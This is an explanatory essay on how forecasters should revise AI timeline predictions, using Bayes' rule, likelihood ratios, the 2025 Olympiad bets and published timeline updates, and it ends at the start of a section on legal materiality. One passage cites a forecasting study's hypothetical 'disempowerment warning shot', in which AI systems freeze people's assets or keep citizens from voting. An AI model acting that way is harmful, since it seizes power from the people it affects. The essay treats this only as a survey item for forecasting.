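# How Forecasters Should Update on AI Developments: Criteria for Significant Change

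## What an AI forecast is and what it means to update it

AI forecasting means assigning probabilities to future developments in artificial intelligence, such as a system matching some human ability by a given date, a test score reaching a given level, or a government restricting the training of new models. Research groups, academics and users of public prediction platforms make these forecasts, and other people rely on them to judge how soon they need to prepare for such developments. Relevant news arrives every week, so much of a forecaster's work is deciding whether it justifies changing those probabilities.

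In November 2026, several forecasters changed their AI forecasts by a year or more within days of a single report. On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported on AI research inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to the summary in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, had given a 50% chance that AI able to take over AI research entirely would arrive before 2029. His colleague Eli Lifland's midpoint had been around 2030, according to a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published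 on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that all of them, including Kokotajlo, now thought such AI was likely to arrive in 2027.

Mowshowitz thought the new dates were an improvement, but he put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. Readers need to know what a forecast contains to see what he and the AI Futures Project disagree about, and by how much.

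### A distribution over dates

The date in an announcement of this kind is usually a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The median comes from a forecast distribution, the probabilities the forecaster gives to every possible date and to the event never happening.

Lifland's forecast from December 2025 shows how much the median leaves out. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the post that introduced the group's current mathematical model, he gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The first two dates are five years apart, while the gap between the last two is more than fifty years. He had also adjusted his own model's output, moving the median about a year and a half later and the 90th percentile 23 years later, so a reader who followed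 only the median would have missed the larger change.

An update can also change how confident a forecast is while leaving its median roughly where it was. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely moved but that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Halstead, however, thought the model was overconfident. With his settings, it gave a 70% chance that coding would be fully automated by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%. His median falls before 2030 either way, but the chance that human programmers are still needed in 2035 roughly doubled, from a little over 10% to 20%, which matters to someone planning a career or a pension fund.

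The mode, the single most likely year, is different again. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely year. Other team members had medians later than 2028. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that newspapers had misreported the group's changes of view.

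The dispute between Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project seems smaller than it sounds. "Likely in 2027" and "a bit less than likely in 2027" may be only several percentage points apart, with one above 50% and the other below.

### The milestone

A date also needs an event. The AI Futures Project uses a series of milestones, which its model reaches in order:

- **Automated Coder (AC).** The leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
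- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. Besides coding, this requires what the group calls research taste: skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** The system is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so that it could automate all white-collar work.

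Metaculus, a public platform that pools its users' forecasts, has two long-running questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Each resolves when a single system passes a list of tests. For "weakly general AI", the system must pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human), solve 90% of a set of common-sense sentence puzzles, score in the top quarter on the math section of the American SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. For the "first general AI system", it must pass a harder, two-hour Turing test, score highly on exams in many subjects and on programming problems, and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions.

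The same news can therefore change one of these forecasts and not another. In August the AI Futures Project had early results from a group called P-Zero Research, in which the model Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on a set of checkable tasks. Lifland responded by raising the rate at which he expects AI's research taste to improve, which shortens his forecast of the time from AC to SAR. Halstead took the results as evidence about AC as well, reasoning that if human-level taste is closer than he had guessed, human-level coding probably is too. Neither inference is much evidence about the model car task in the harder Metaculus question. A forecaster on that question would want news about robots, or an argument that automated researchers would soon solve robotics.

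The choice of milestone can affect a forecast more than any piece of news. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Answers also depended heavily on whether the surveyors asked for the probability by a given year or for the year matching a given probability. Some public statements have no defined milestone. Lifland wrote in November that he feared humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to twelve months. A reader at OpenAI pointed out that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others use them to mean a gradual loss of influence. Nobody can score a forecast like that, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence against it.

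### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

The November forecast of SAR in 2027 is conditional, meaning that it applies only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. An unconditional forecast covers what will actually happen, so it has to include the chance of such a slowdown.

The unconditional forecast is a weighted average of conditional ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down and 20% if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 40% likely. The unconditional probability is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50%. If the large AI companies then announce a credible joint pause, and the forecaster raises the chance of a slowdown to 60%, the unconditional probability falls to 40%, while the probability conditional on no slowdown stays at 70%. Two people who agree about everything could therefore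 respond differently to the announcement, one lowering an unconditional forecast by ten points and the other leaving a conditional forecast unchanged.

Worlds with a slowdown differ from the others in more than the slowdown, because governments are more likely to restrain AI when it is advancing alarmingly fast. The gap between 70% and 20% therefore shouldn't be read as the effect of a slowdown. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes this as a known flaw in conditional forecasting, since people who ask such questions usually want to know about causes.

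### Two measures of progress

Forecasters get most of their evidence about AI's abilities from a few summary measures, two of which come up constantly. One is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes how to find the horizon. Researchers time human experts on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate. The tasks have to vary widely in length. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the original collection combined three test sets, ranging from snippets of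 programming work that take a person between one and thirty seconds to research problems on which most experts make progress given eight hours. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the 50% horizon at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

The success rate matters as much as the length. METR first put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, a record, and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* described as about the same as older models. On a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, the odds of success are (h/t)^β, where t is the task length, h the 50% horizon and β the curve's steepness. The two figures imply a β of about 0.58,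 so halving the length of a task at the 50% horizon raised the model's chance of success only from 50% to about 60%. A twelve-hour horizon also does not mean that the model can replace a person for twelve hours. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that real work is much messier than the test tasks and the horizons on it much shorter. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to AC.

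The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no such natural unit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, calculates a single score for each model from its results on many benchmarks (standard tests), using a statistical fit that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. This puts strong and weak models on the same scale even if they took few of the same tests. Only differences between scores are meaningful. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year, and observed that the leading AI company's revenue had so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that METR measured Anthropic's progress on the AECI, the company's internal version of the index.

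### The arithmetic of an update

Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs learning from evidence, is easiest to use in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance to SAR arriving in 2027 has odds of 1 to 4. If she then sees a report that she considers three times as likely if SAR arrives in 2027 as if it arrives later or never, her odds triple to 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

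A forecaster updates a whole distribution the same way. She multiplies the probability of each period by the relative likelihood of the evidence given that period, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

| SAR arrives | Before | Relative likelihood of the report | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| 2028–2030 | 35% | 1 | 25% |
| After 2030, or never | 45% | 1 | 32% |

Her median lies in 2028–2030 before the report and after it, although the probability of the earliest period has more than doubled.

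A likelihood ratio compares the probabilities that two views gave to the same outcome. In November, Lifland and colleagues noted that even the most aggressive settings of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by that month, which is roughly what they took METR's findings to imply. That is a striking miss, but the size of the update also depends on the rival view. If the rival gave the outcome 12%, the outcome favours it by more than three to one; if it gave 40%, by more than ten to one. The update also depends on how reliable the evidence is, since the forecasters had only an uncertain estimate of the speedup.

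### Updates one can see coming

Bayes' rule implies that a forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, each weighted by her chance of ending up there. This is called the conservation of expected evidence. Suppose the forecaster in the table knows that the report is coming, and thinks it 60% likely to find a large acceleration if SAR is coming in 2027 and 20% likely otherwise. She therefore gives such a finding a probability of 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%. Her forecast should rise to 43% if the report finds a large acceleration and fall to 11% if it doesn't. The weighted average, 0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11%, is 20%, which is her current forecast. If she is confident that the report will raise her forecast, 20% is already too low and she should raise it now.

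In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), Mowshowitz argued that any forecaster who needed to make a major update after METR's report had made a mistake beforehand. He made only minor changes himself. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that their research was speeding up, and six weeks earlier Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

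That is too strong as a general rule. The forecaster above goes from 20% to 43% without having made any error, because she saw something she had thought 28% likely. Conservation of expected evidence rules out updates whose direction is predictable in advance, but it allows large ones. A long series of updates in the same direction is a better sign that something is wrong, and here Mowshowitz has some support. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions), AI experts and Todd himself had all expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had expected slightly faster progress. But those who underestimated progress were watching the same technology over the same months, so their shared error is closer to one surprise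 than to dozens. The AI Futures Project has updated in both directions. Its dates for automated coding became several years later during 2025, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The principle applies to probabilities but not to medians. Each year that passes without SAR rules out the earliest dates in the distribution, so the median of the remaining dates moves later. A forecaster can predict this shift without being inconsistent, because the chance that SAR arrives during the year balances it.

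### Why a published forecast changes

New evidence is only one reason a published date can change. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier attempt to calculate when AI would automate its own development, gave 2040 for AGI when he built it. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and the same equations with the newer figures give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

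A forecast can change because the forecaster improved the model, even when there is little new evidence about AI. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, and the group said its improved treatment of AI research automation had changed its views more than new data had. In August 2026 it revised the model again to reflect that a discovery about how to train AI takes effect only once somebody trains a model with it. This revision lowered the probability of very fast advances after coding is fully automated. Such changes are evidence about the quality of the earlier forecast, not about AI, so someone who never used the old model has no reason to update on them. To separate the effect of new data from that of model changes, a forecaster can run the old model on the new data and see how much of the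 shift remains.

Lastly, the forecaster may have changed the question. In August the AI Futures Project admitted that it had never been clear whether its dates were for when milestones would actually appear or for when they would appear if progress went as fast as technically feasible. Its supporting documents implied that the authors had allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays. In practice they had not thought much about this, and some had explicitly assumed there would be no such delays. They decided that all their forecasts would from then on be conditional on the fastest feasible pace. An author who had been adding a year for possible regulation would now publish a date one year earlier, even though his views had not changed.

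This makes it risky to compare two of the group's headline dates directly. Kokotajlo's April median of mid-2028 is for AC, while the November post's 2027 date is for SAR, which comes after AC in the group's model. His expectations therefore moved by more than the roughly one-year gap between the dates. The April median also predates the decision about slowdowns, and how much of the difference this explains depends on what he was assuming at the time.

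## How much a piece of news should move a forecast

When news is the reason for changing a forecast, the likelihood ratio determines the size of the change. The forecaster has to estimate that ratio herself, which she can do in three steps:

1. Name at least two rival hypotheses that lead to different forecasts, such as "AI research is accelerating" and "AI research is continuing at last year's pace".
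2. State the result and its date exactly, and estimate how probable each hypothesis made that result by that date, given what she knew beforehand.
3. Divide one probability by the other and multiply her prior odds by the result.

Forecasters should do the second step for every hypothesis, not just the one the news brings to mind. An impressive new model is no evidence of acceleration if it would be just as likely at last year's pace.

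Results that nearly everyone expected therefore tend to have ratios close to 1. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median forecasts in a survey with the results. On FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. The Cybench result was further from the forecast, so it is the better place to start looking for a hypothesis that deserves more weight.

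Bayes' rule also limits how far a result can move a forecast. The new probability of a hypothesis cannot exceed its old probability divided by the probability the forecaster gave to the result. A result she thought 50% likely can therefore at most double the probability of a hypothesis, while one she thought 5% likely can multiply it by up to twenty.

### The 2025 Olympiad forecasts

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how abruptly AI will advance, were looking for a near-term event on which their forecasts differed. They settled on AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students have nine hours to solve six problems. Christiano recorded the forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave about an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would reach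 gold level at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano treated these as forecasts of the same event.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems, exactly enough for gold. The result had been about twice as probable on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so a reader who had given the two views even odds should have moved to 67% for Yudkowsky's, and one who had started at 20% should have moved to 33%. If no AI had reached gold, an outcome with a probability of 92% on Christiano's view and 84% on Yudkowsky's, the reader with even odds should have moved only to 52% for Christiano's. Christiano pointed out at the time that Yudkowsky could earn more credit by publicly stating a higher probability, though he would also have lost more credit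 if he had been wrong.

The ratio of 2:1 applies only to those two views, and the same event can have a different ratio for other questions. Christiano wrote in advance how a gold would change two of his own forecasts. His probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt advance, from 30% to perhaps 50%. These changes imply ratios of 2:1 and about 2.3:1. He also listed questions on which he thought a gold would have little bearing. One was whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. Proving theorems by machine was not such a field, since companies had until then invested little in it.

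Christiano conceded the bet. A comment under his post reports that he confirmed the outcome and that a public prediction market on the bet resolved to yes. Some months earlier, he had written on the page of that market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. When they published the forecasts, Yudkowsky had emphasized the other bets he had proposed, such as one on the world economy doubling within four years, which he considered more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Mowshowitz, in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), thought the outcome was not clear-cut, because Christiano had mostly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither model did. Christiano had given an AI a 4% chance of solving it, but Yudkowsky never gave a probability, so nobody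 can calculate the ratio of their probabilities.

Even a 2:1 update may be too large. Christiano originally wrote that, after a gold, people who listened to both men should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as him. A commenter called that far too strong, given how little effort either man had put into the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote. He said the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, which is imperfect evidence about whose model of AI is right. To include this doubt in the calculation, suppose there is a 25% chance that the two worldviews imply 8% and 16%, and a 75% chance that both imply 12% and the difference was noise. The result then had a probability of 11% under one worldview and 13% under the other, a ratio of about 1.2:1, which moves even odds to 54%.

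### Describing the result, and doing it beforehand

"Gold at the Olympiad" leaves out details that change the ratio. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, on a scale where the hardest problems score 50. He rated the five problems that the models solved at 25 or below and the unsolved one at 50. In May, a Google model had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest, and in 2024 AlphaProof, Google's specialised system for writing formal proofs, had solved one rated 40 at the Olympiad. Models could therefore have solved the five problems even if AI had barely improved since spring, but solving the sixth would have required extremely fast progress.

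The difficulty of an exam paper does not depend on the speed of AI research, so a forecaster should take it as given when she estimates her probabilities. With this paper, she might put the chance of a gold at 80% if progress since spring had been fast and 60% if it had been slow. The ratio is about 1.3:1, so the gold is much weaker evidence of fast progress than it seemed from the headlines.

Mowshowitz was more impressed by how the companies had done it. Both used general language models that wrote proofs in ordinary prose, whereas AlphaProof worked in a formal language. Christiano had expected that any AI that won gold would most likely be a traditional theorem prover in a year with a low threshold. The result could have a larger ratio for a question about whether general training methods extend to tasks with hard-to-check answers than it had for the original bet. Epoch AI concedes part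 of this point. It saw a real advance in reliability, because each model had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

Forecasters need to set these probabilities before the result is known, because afterwards almost any outcome can seem to have been likely. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, a post written after the announcements, started from an 80% time horizon of 20 minutes for OpenAI's model o3. It assumed that horizons for mathematics double every three months, and it counted nine months of progress, three since o3's release and six for an assumed lag between what companies have and what they release. The result was 160 minutes, well above the 90 minutes that contestants have for each problem. A reader replied that the phrase "was predictable" made them suspicious. With no lag and a doubling every four months, the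 same method gives 34 minutes, and gold looks unlikely.

Some people did commit themselves in advance. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* set out before the contest what different results would mean. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* asked people who disagreed to state their views early. Its author thought many of them had no settled expectation, so no result would surprise them and they would learn nothing.

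### When expected news does not arrive

A hypothesis becomes less probable when an event it made likely by a certain date hasn't happened by then. Suppose a forecaster gives 25% to AI research becoming fully automated within four years. She thinks some striking result has a 40% chance of appearing this year if that will happen and a 10% chance if it won't. If the result appears, the ratio of those chances is 4:1, and her 25% becomes 57%. If it doesn't, the chances of its absence were 60% and 90%, a ratio of 2:3, and her 25% falls to 18%. The fall is smaller than the rise because she gave the result less than an even chance even if full automation is coming within four years. Many people notice an announcement that raises a forecast by about thirty points but more easily overlook a year without one, which should lower it by seven.

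Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made an update of this kind in August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, as companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and made much larger training runs work. On those arguments, 50% time horizons might have reached 8 hours by August, but GPT-5's was about three hours. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress had sped up, but by less than he had thought plausible.

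His probabilities for full automation of AI research and development changed as follows. The last column is each new probability divided by the old one.

| Full automation arrives | Start of 2025 | August 2025 | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.6 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |

Greenblatt in effect treated the year's evidence as twice as probable if full automation comes in the four years from the start of 2029 as if it comes earlier. The probability of automation in that middle period rose because the evidence was mixed. Progress at or somewhat above the trend counted against an imminent leap, but also against the view that AI had levelled off soon after GPT-4. He thought this was a reasonable case for raising his probability for 2033, but judged that the evidence for slower progress outweighed it.

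The missing 8-hour horizon mattered to him because full automation before 2029 would require all the later steps to go unusually fast. He thought research might start to speed up substantially once AI could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. He gave AI about a 25% chance of reaching that point by the start of 2028, which would require horizons to double every 96 days on average. After that, he expected that automating research engineering would probably take more than a year, and automating the rest of research a further three to eighteen months.

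A reader of the Redwood Research post asked whether Greenblatt was overreacting to a single release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, or to avoid alarming the public, while it continued to develop stronger models. Greenblatt replied that most of his update did not come from GPT-5, which had only prompted him to write down what he had concluded from the year so far. He suggested that a title about 2025 "as of GPT-5" would have been more accurate. The post supports him, since its main evidence is the doubling times and the lack of a large jump from several big training runs.

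The reader's alternative explanation matters because silence is strong evidence only if the news would have come out. In another comment on the Redwood Research post, a commenter recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company would not release a model with Olympiad-level mathematics for many months, which suggested that GPT-5 lagged well behind the company's internal models. In the invented example above, suppose that a company which achieved the striking result would reveal it within the year only half the time. The chances of seeing it then drop to 20% and 5%, the chances of not seeing it rise to 80% and 95%, and the forecaster's 25% falls only to 22%.

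A result that arrives late can reverse an earlier update. Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days, so GPT-5's three hours would grow to a little over six by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours, although he had warned that METR's tasks might not measure horizons beyond about 8 hours well. His August update was still reasonable, because he had earlier thought an 8-hour horizon by August more likely than it turned out to be. But a forecaster who lowers her probability when an expected result fails to appear should be equally willing to raise it if the result arrives later.

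### When the report may be wrong

Forecasters usually learn of an event from somebody's report, and what they should update on is the fact that the report appeared. Suppose an event had a 40% probability on one view and 8% on another, so that the event itself would favour the first view by 5:1. Suppose also that such reports appear 90% of the time when the event has happened and 20% of the time when it hasn't. The report can then come about in two ways:

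| | First view | Second view |
|---|---|---|
| Event happened, and a report appeared | 40% × 90% = 36% | 8% × 90% = 7.2% |
| Event did not happen, but a report appeared | 60% × 20% = 12% | 92% × 20% = 18.4% |
| Probability of the report | 48% | 25.6% |

The ratio is 48 to 25.6, or about 1.9:1. A reader who starts at even odds should move to 65%, but if she knew for certain that the event had happened, she should move to 83%. If the second view is right, most such reports are false.

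The rate of false reports matters far more here than the rate of missed events. Eliminating missed events would raise the ratio only to 2:1, while cutting the rate of false reports from 20% to 2% would raise it to 4.1:1. Before updating on a leak or a company's claim, a forecaster should ask how often she sees similar claims that turn out to be wrong.

One announcement can contain claims of different reliability. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's proofs. OpenAI stayed outside the official process and used three former medallists as graders, but it published its proofs, and Mowshowitz reasoned that somebody would have noticed a serious mistake. He was less sure of OpenAI's claim that the model relied on general methods with little training aimed at the Olympiad. He was inclined to believe it, but there was only the company's word for it. A reader could reasonably accept the score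 almost in full and still heavily discount the claim about methods, the part that mattered most for forecasts of AI in general.

A retracted report can still be true. Before Google announced its silver-medal result in 2024, a trader in the Olympiad market linked to an article that had reported the result, but which the publisher had since withdrawn. The trader noted that the article might be wrong or might have broken an embargo, and Google's announcement later confirmed the result.

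### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose Google later confirmed the event in the table above beyond doubt. The reader's total update should then be 5:1. She has already updated by 1.9:1 on the report, so the confirmation should move her by only a further 2.7:1. If she multiplied by 5 again, her total update would be more than 9:1 from one event.

As a general rule, a forecaster judges the likelihood ratio of each new item given the evidence she has already counted. When a company launches a model, it publishes a table of benchmark results, and newspapers report both. If she gives the launch a ratio of 3:1 and then counts the table and the coverage as separate evidence at 3:1 each, she multiplies her odds by 27. That raises a 20% probability to 87%, while a single update would raise it to 43%. Once the launch had happened, newspapers would have covered it whichever hypothesis was true,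 so the coverage has a ratio of about 1. The table may add a little if it contains something the launch did not already imply.

Updating on other people's forecasts can also lead a reader to count the same evidence twice. A reader who updated on METR's November 2026 report about Anthropic, and again because the AI Futures Project moved its dates, would have counted much of the report twice. The group's new dates are still useful to her if its members know things she doesn't, or have thought harder about the report than she has.

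The two Olympiad golds are a less obvious case. They came from different companies using somewhat different methods, and Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, took Google's parallel success as a sign of how fast AI was progressing. But both models took the same exam and solved the same five problems. Once a reader knew about OpenAI's gold and how easy those five problems were, Google's gold was fairly likely, whatever the reader's view of AI progress. Google's result was mainly useful as a check on OpenAI's claim, because it showed, with official grading, that a language model could reach that score.

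When gradual progress leads to a newsworthy event, forecasters can easily count the earlier progress twice. In a series of median forecasts that Mowshowitz reproduced, the expected date of the first AI gold moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024, so most of the change came before the event. Christiano's planned increase from 25% to 40% for transformative AI by 2040 applied to his forecast of early 2022. By July 2025, Mowshowitz observed, many people already gave 40% to dates like 2029. A forecaster who doubled their odds again that month would have counted some of the previous three years' progress twice.

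### What developers choose to publish

Developers choose which results to announce, which changes how probable an announcement is. In July 2025 Terence Tao, a mathematician and former Olympiad medallist, illustrated this with an imaginary team leader who submits only the best of six students' solutions to each problem, or who quietly withdraws the team if none does well. Students who might not reliably win bronze under normal rules could then appear to win gold reliably. Tao said he would not comment on any company's self-reported result unless the company had disclosed its method before the competition.

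Announcing only successes can greatly reduce the likelihood ratio. Suppose a strong system has a 60% chance of winning gold in any one attempt and a weak one has a 5% chance. If the company makes a single attempt, announced in advance, and it succeeds, the ratio is 12:1 in favour of the strong system. If the company secretly makes twenty independent attempts and announces only a success, the strong system is almost certain to produce an announcement, but the weak one also produces one 64% of the time, so the ratio is only about 1.6:1.

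Under Christiano's terms for conceding the bet, which he posted on the page of the *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* market, a company could not run a hundred systems, or make a hundred full attempts, and report whichever won gold. It could generate many candidate answers if the system itself chose the one to submit. A hundred different companies could also each make an attempt, and a single success would count. A forecaster who applies the same terms to her own updates still has to remember that a lucky success is more likely when many companies try.

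Independent tests on a fixed list of models avoid part of the problem, because the tester publishes the failures too. MathArena, a project that runs AI models on new mathematics contests, gave the 2025 Olympiad problems to models that were already available. None reached gold. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, solving one of the medium problems outright in its best attempts, and Grok 4 scored 11.9%. The two gold-level systems were unreleased, so readers had no such list to compare them with.

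Sometimes the choice to publish is informative. In July 2025 a small company called Harmonic announced that it would reveal its Olympiad result a week later. Mowshowitz remarked that this would be odd without a gold. Harmonic's system had solved the same five problems. A reader who inferred a gold from the first announcement had little reason to update when the score came out.

### Events without precedent

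Some people object that this arithmetic has no basis when the event has never happened before. Insurers can count past house fires, but there are no past cases of AI automating its own research to count. On this view, the 8% and the 16% are two people's hunches, and their ratio only looks precise.

The Olympiad forecasts give the objection some support. Christiano's first figure for the end of 2025 was below 4%. He raised it to 8% within a week, after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, although AI had made no progress in the meantime. If he had stayed at 4%, the ratio would have been 4:1, and a reader who started at even odds would have moved to 80% instead of 67%.

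But his reason for raising it also shows how a forecaster can estimate the probability of an event that has never occurred. No AI had won gold, but decades of past Olympiad papers were available. Christiano considered which kinds of problem a machine might solve, such as geometry and certain inequalities and equations, and estimated that these would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years. An explicit model like this breaks an unprecedented event into parts that have some record, and other people can check each part.

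Forecasters can use rival models in the same way for the automation of research. Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days. He gave a 10–15% chance that growth would speed up enough to halve the average doubling time before AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability, and estimated that Kokotajlo would give about 35%. The likelihood ratio will favour Kokotajlo by between 2.3:1 and 3.5:1 if this happens, and Greenblatt by about 1.3:1 or 1.4:1 if it doesn't. The two men can therefore say beforehand how much each outcome should count, even though nobody has yet seen AI do month-long tasks this reliably.

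The reply is weaker when every available model could be wrong. Christiano allowed for this in 2022, when he wrote that a gold would be some evidence that his error bars were too narrow in general. A forecaster can do so by adding a hypothesis that neither model is right. Say she gives 45% to each of two models and 10% to "neither". A result has a 4% chance under the first model and a 1% chance under the second, and she guesses 20% if neither is right. If the result occurs, her probabilities become 42% for the first model, 11% for the second and 47% for "neither". Had she considered only the two models, with equal starting odds, she would have put the first at 80%.

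That 20% is a guess with no model behind it, so the objection still applies here. If she uses 10% instead, the probability of "neither" ends at 31%, and if she uses 40%, it ends at 64%. She can conclude that the news counts against her models, but not how strongly.

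## Which changes are large enough to matter

The likelihood ratio determines the size of an update, but a correct update can still be too small to matter. People often call news "significant", but that word can mean three things: the result was surprising, meaning that the forecaster had given it a low probability; the result changes the forecast; or the new forecast changes what somebody should do. News can be significant in one of these senses without being significant in the others.

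Even an astonishing event can leave a forecast unchanged. For *Conditional Trees*, a Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked eight superforecasters how various events would change their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. One event was an "administrative disempowerment warning shot" by 2030, such as AI systems freezing assets affecting at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year, or keeping at least 5% of its voting-age citizens out of a national election. Seven of the eight gave this an 18% chance on average. If it happened, the average of these seven superforecasters' extinction forecasts would not have changed. Three would have kept the same forecast, and one would have lowered theirs.

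A forecast can also move a long way without changing a decision. In another FRI study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, a participant wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same policy as a 25% chance, since both are far too high. Going from 1% to 25% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 33:1, but even evidence that strong would not change the policy this participant recommends.

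Small movements sometimes matter more. An official who will act once a risk passes 25% should care about news that raises it from 24% to 26%, even though a likelihood ratio of only 1.1:1 is enough to move it that far.

### What securities law means by "material"

American courts have spent decades deciding which facts are important to someone making a decision. They call such facts material, and they usually take their definition from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In 1969 National Industries, which had bought 34% of TSC Industries, proposed to exchange its own securities for all of TSC's assets. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, a shareholder, sued because the statement left out several facts, including that National's president was also chairman of TSC's board.

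A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because managers afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". The Court instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important. The fact had to significantly alter the "total mix" of information available to the shareholder, though it didn't have to change his vote.

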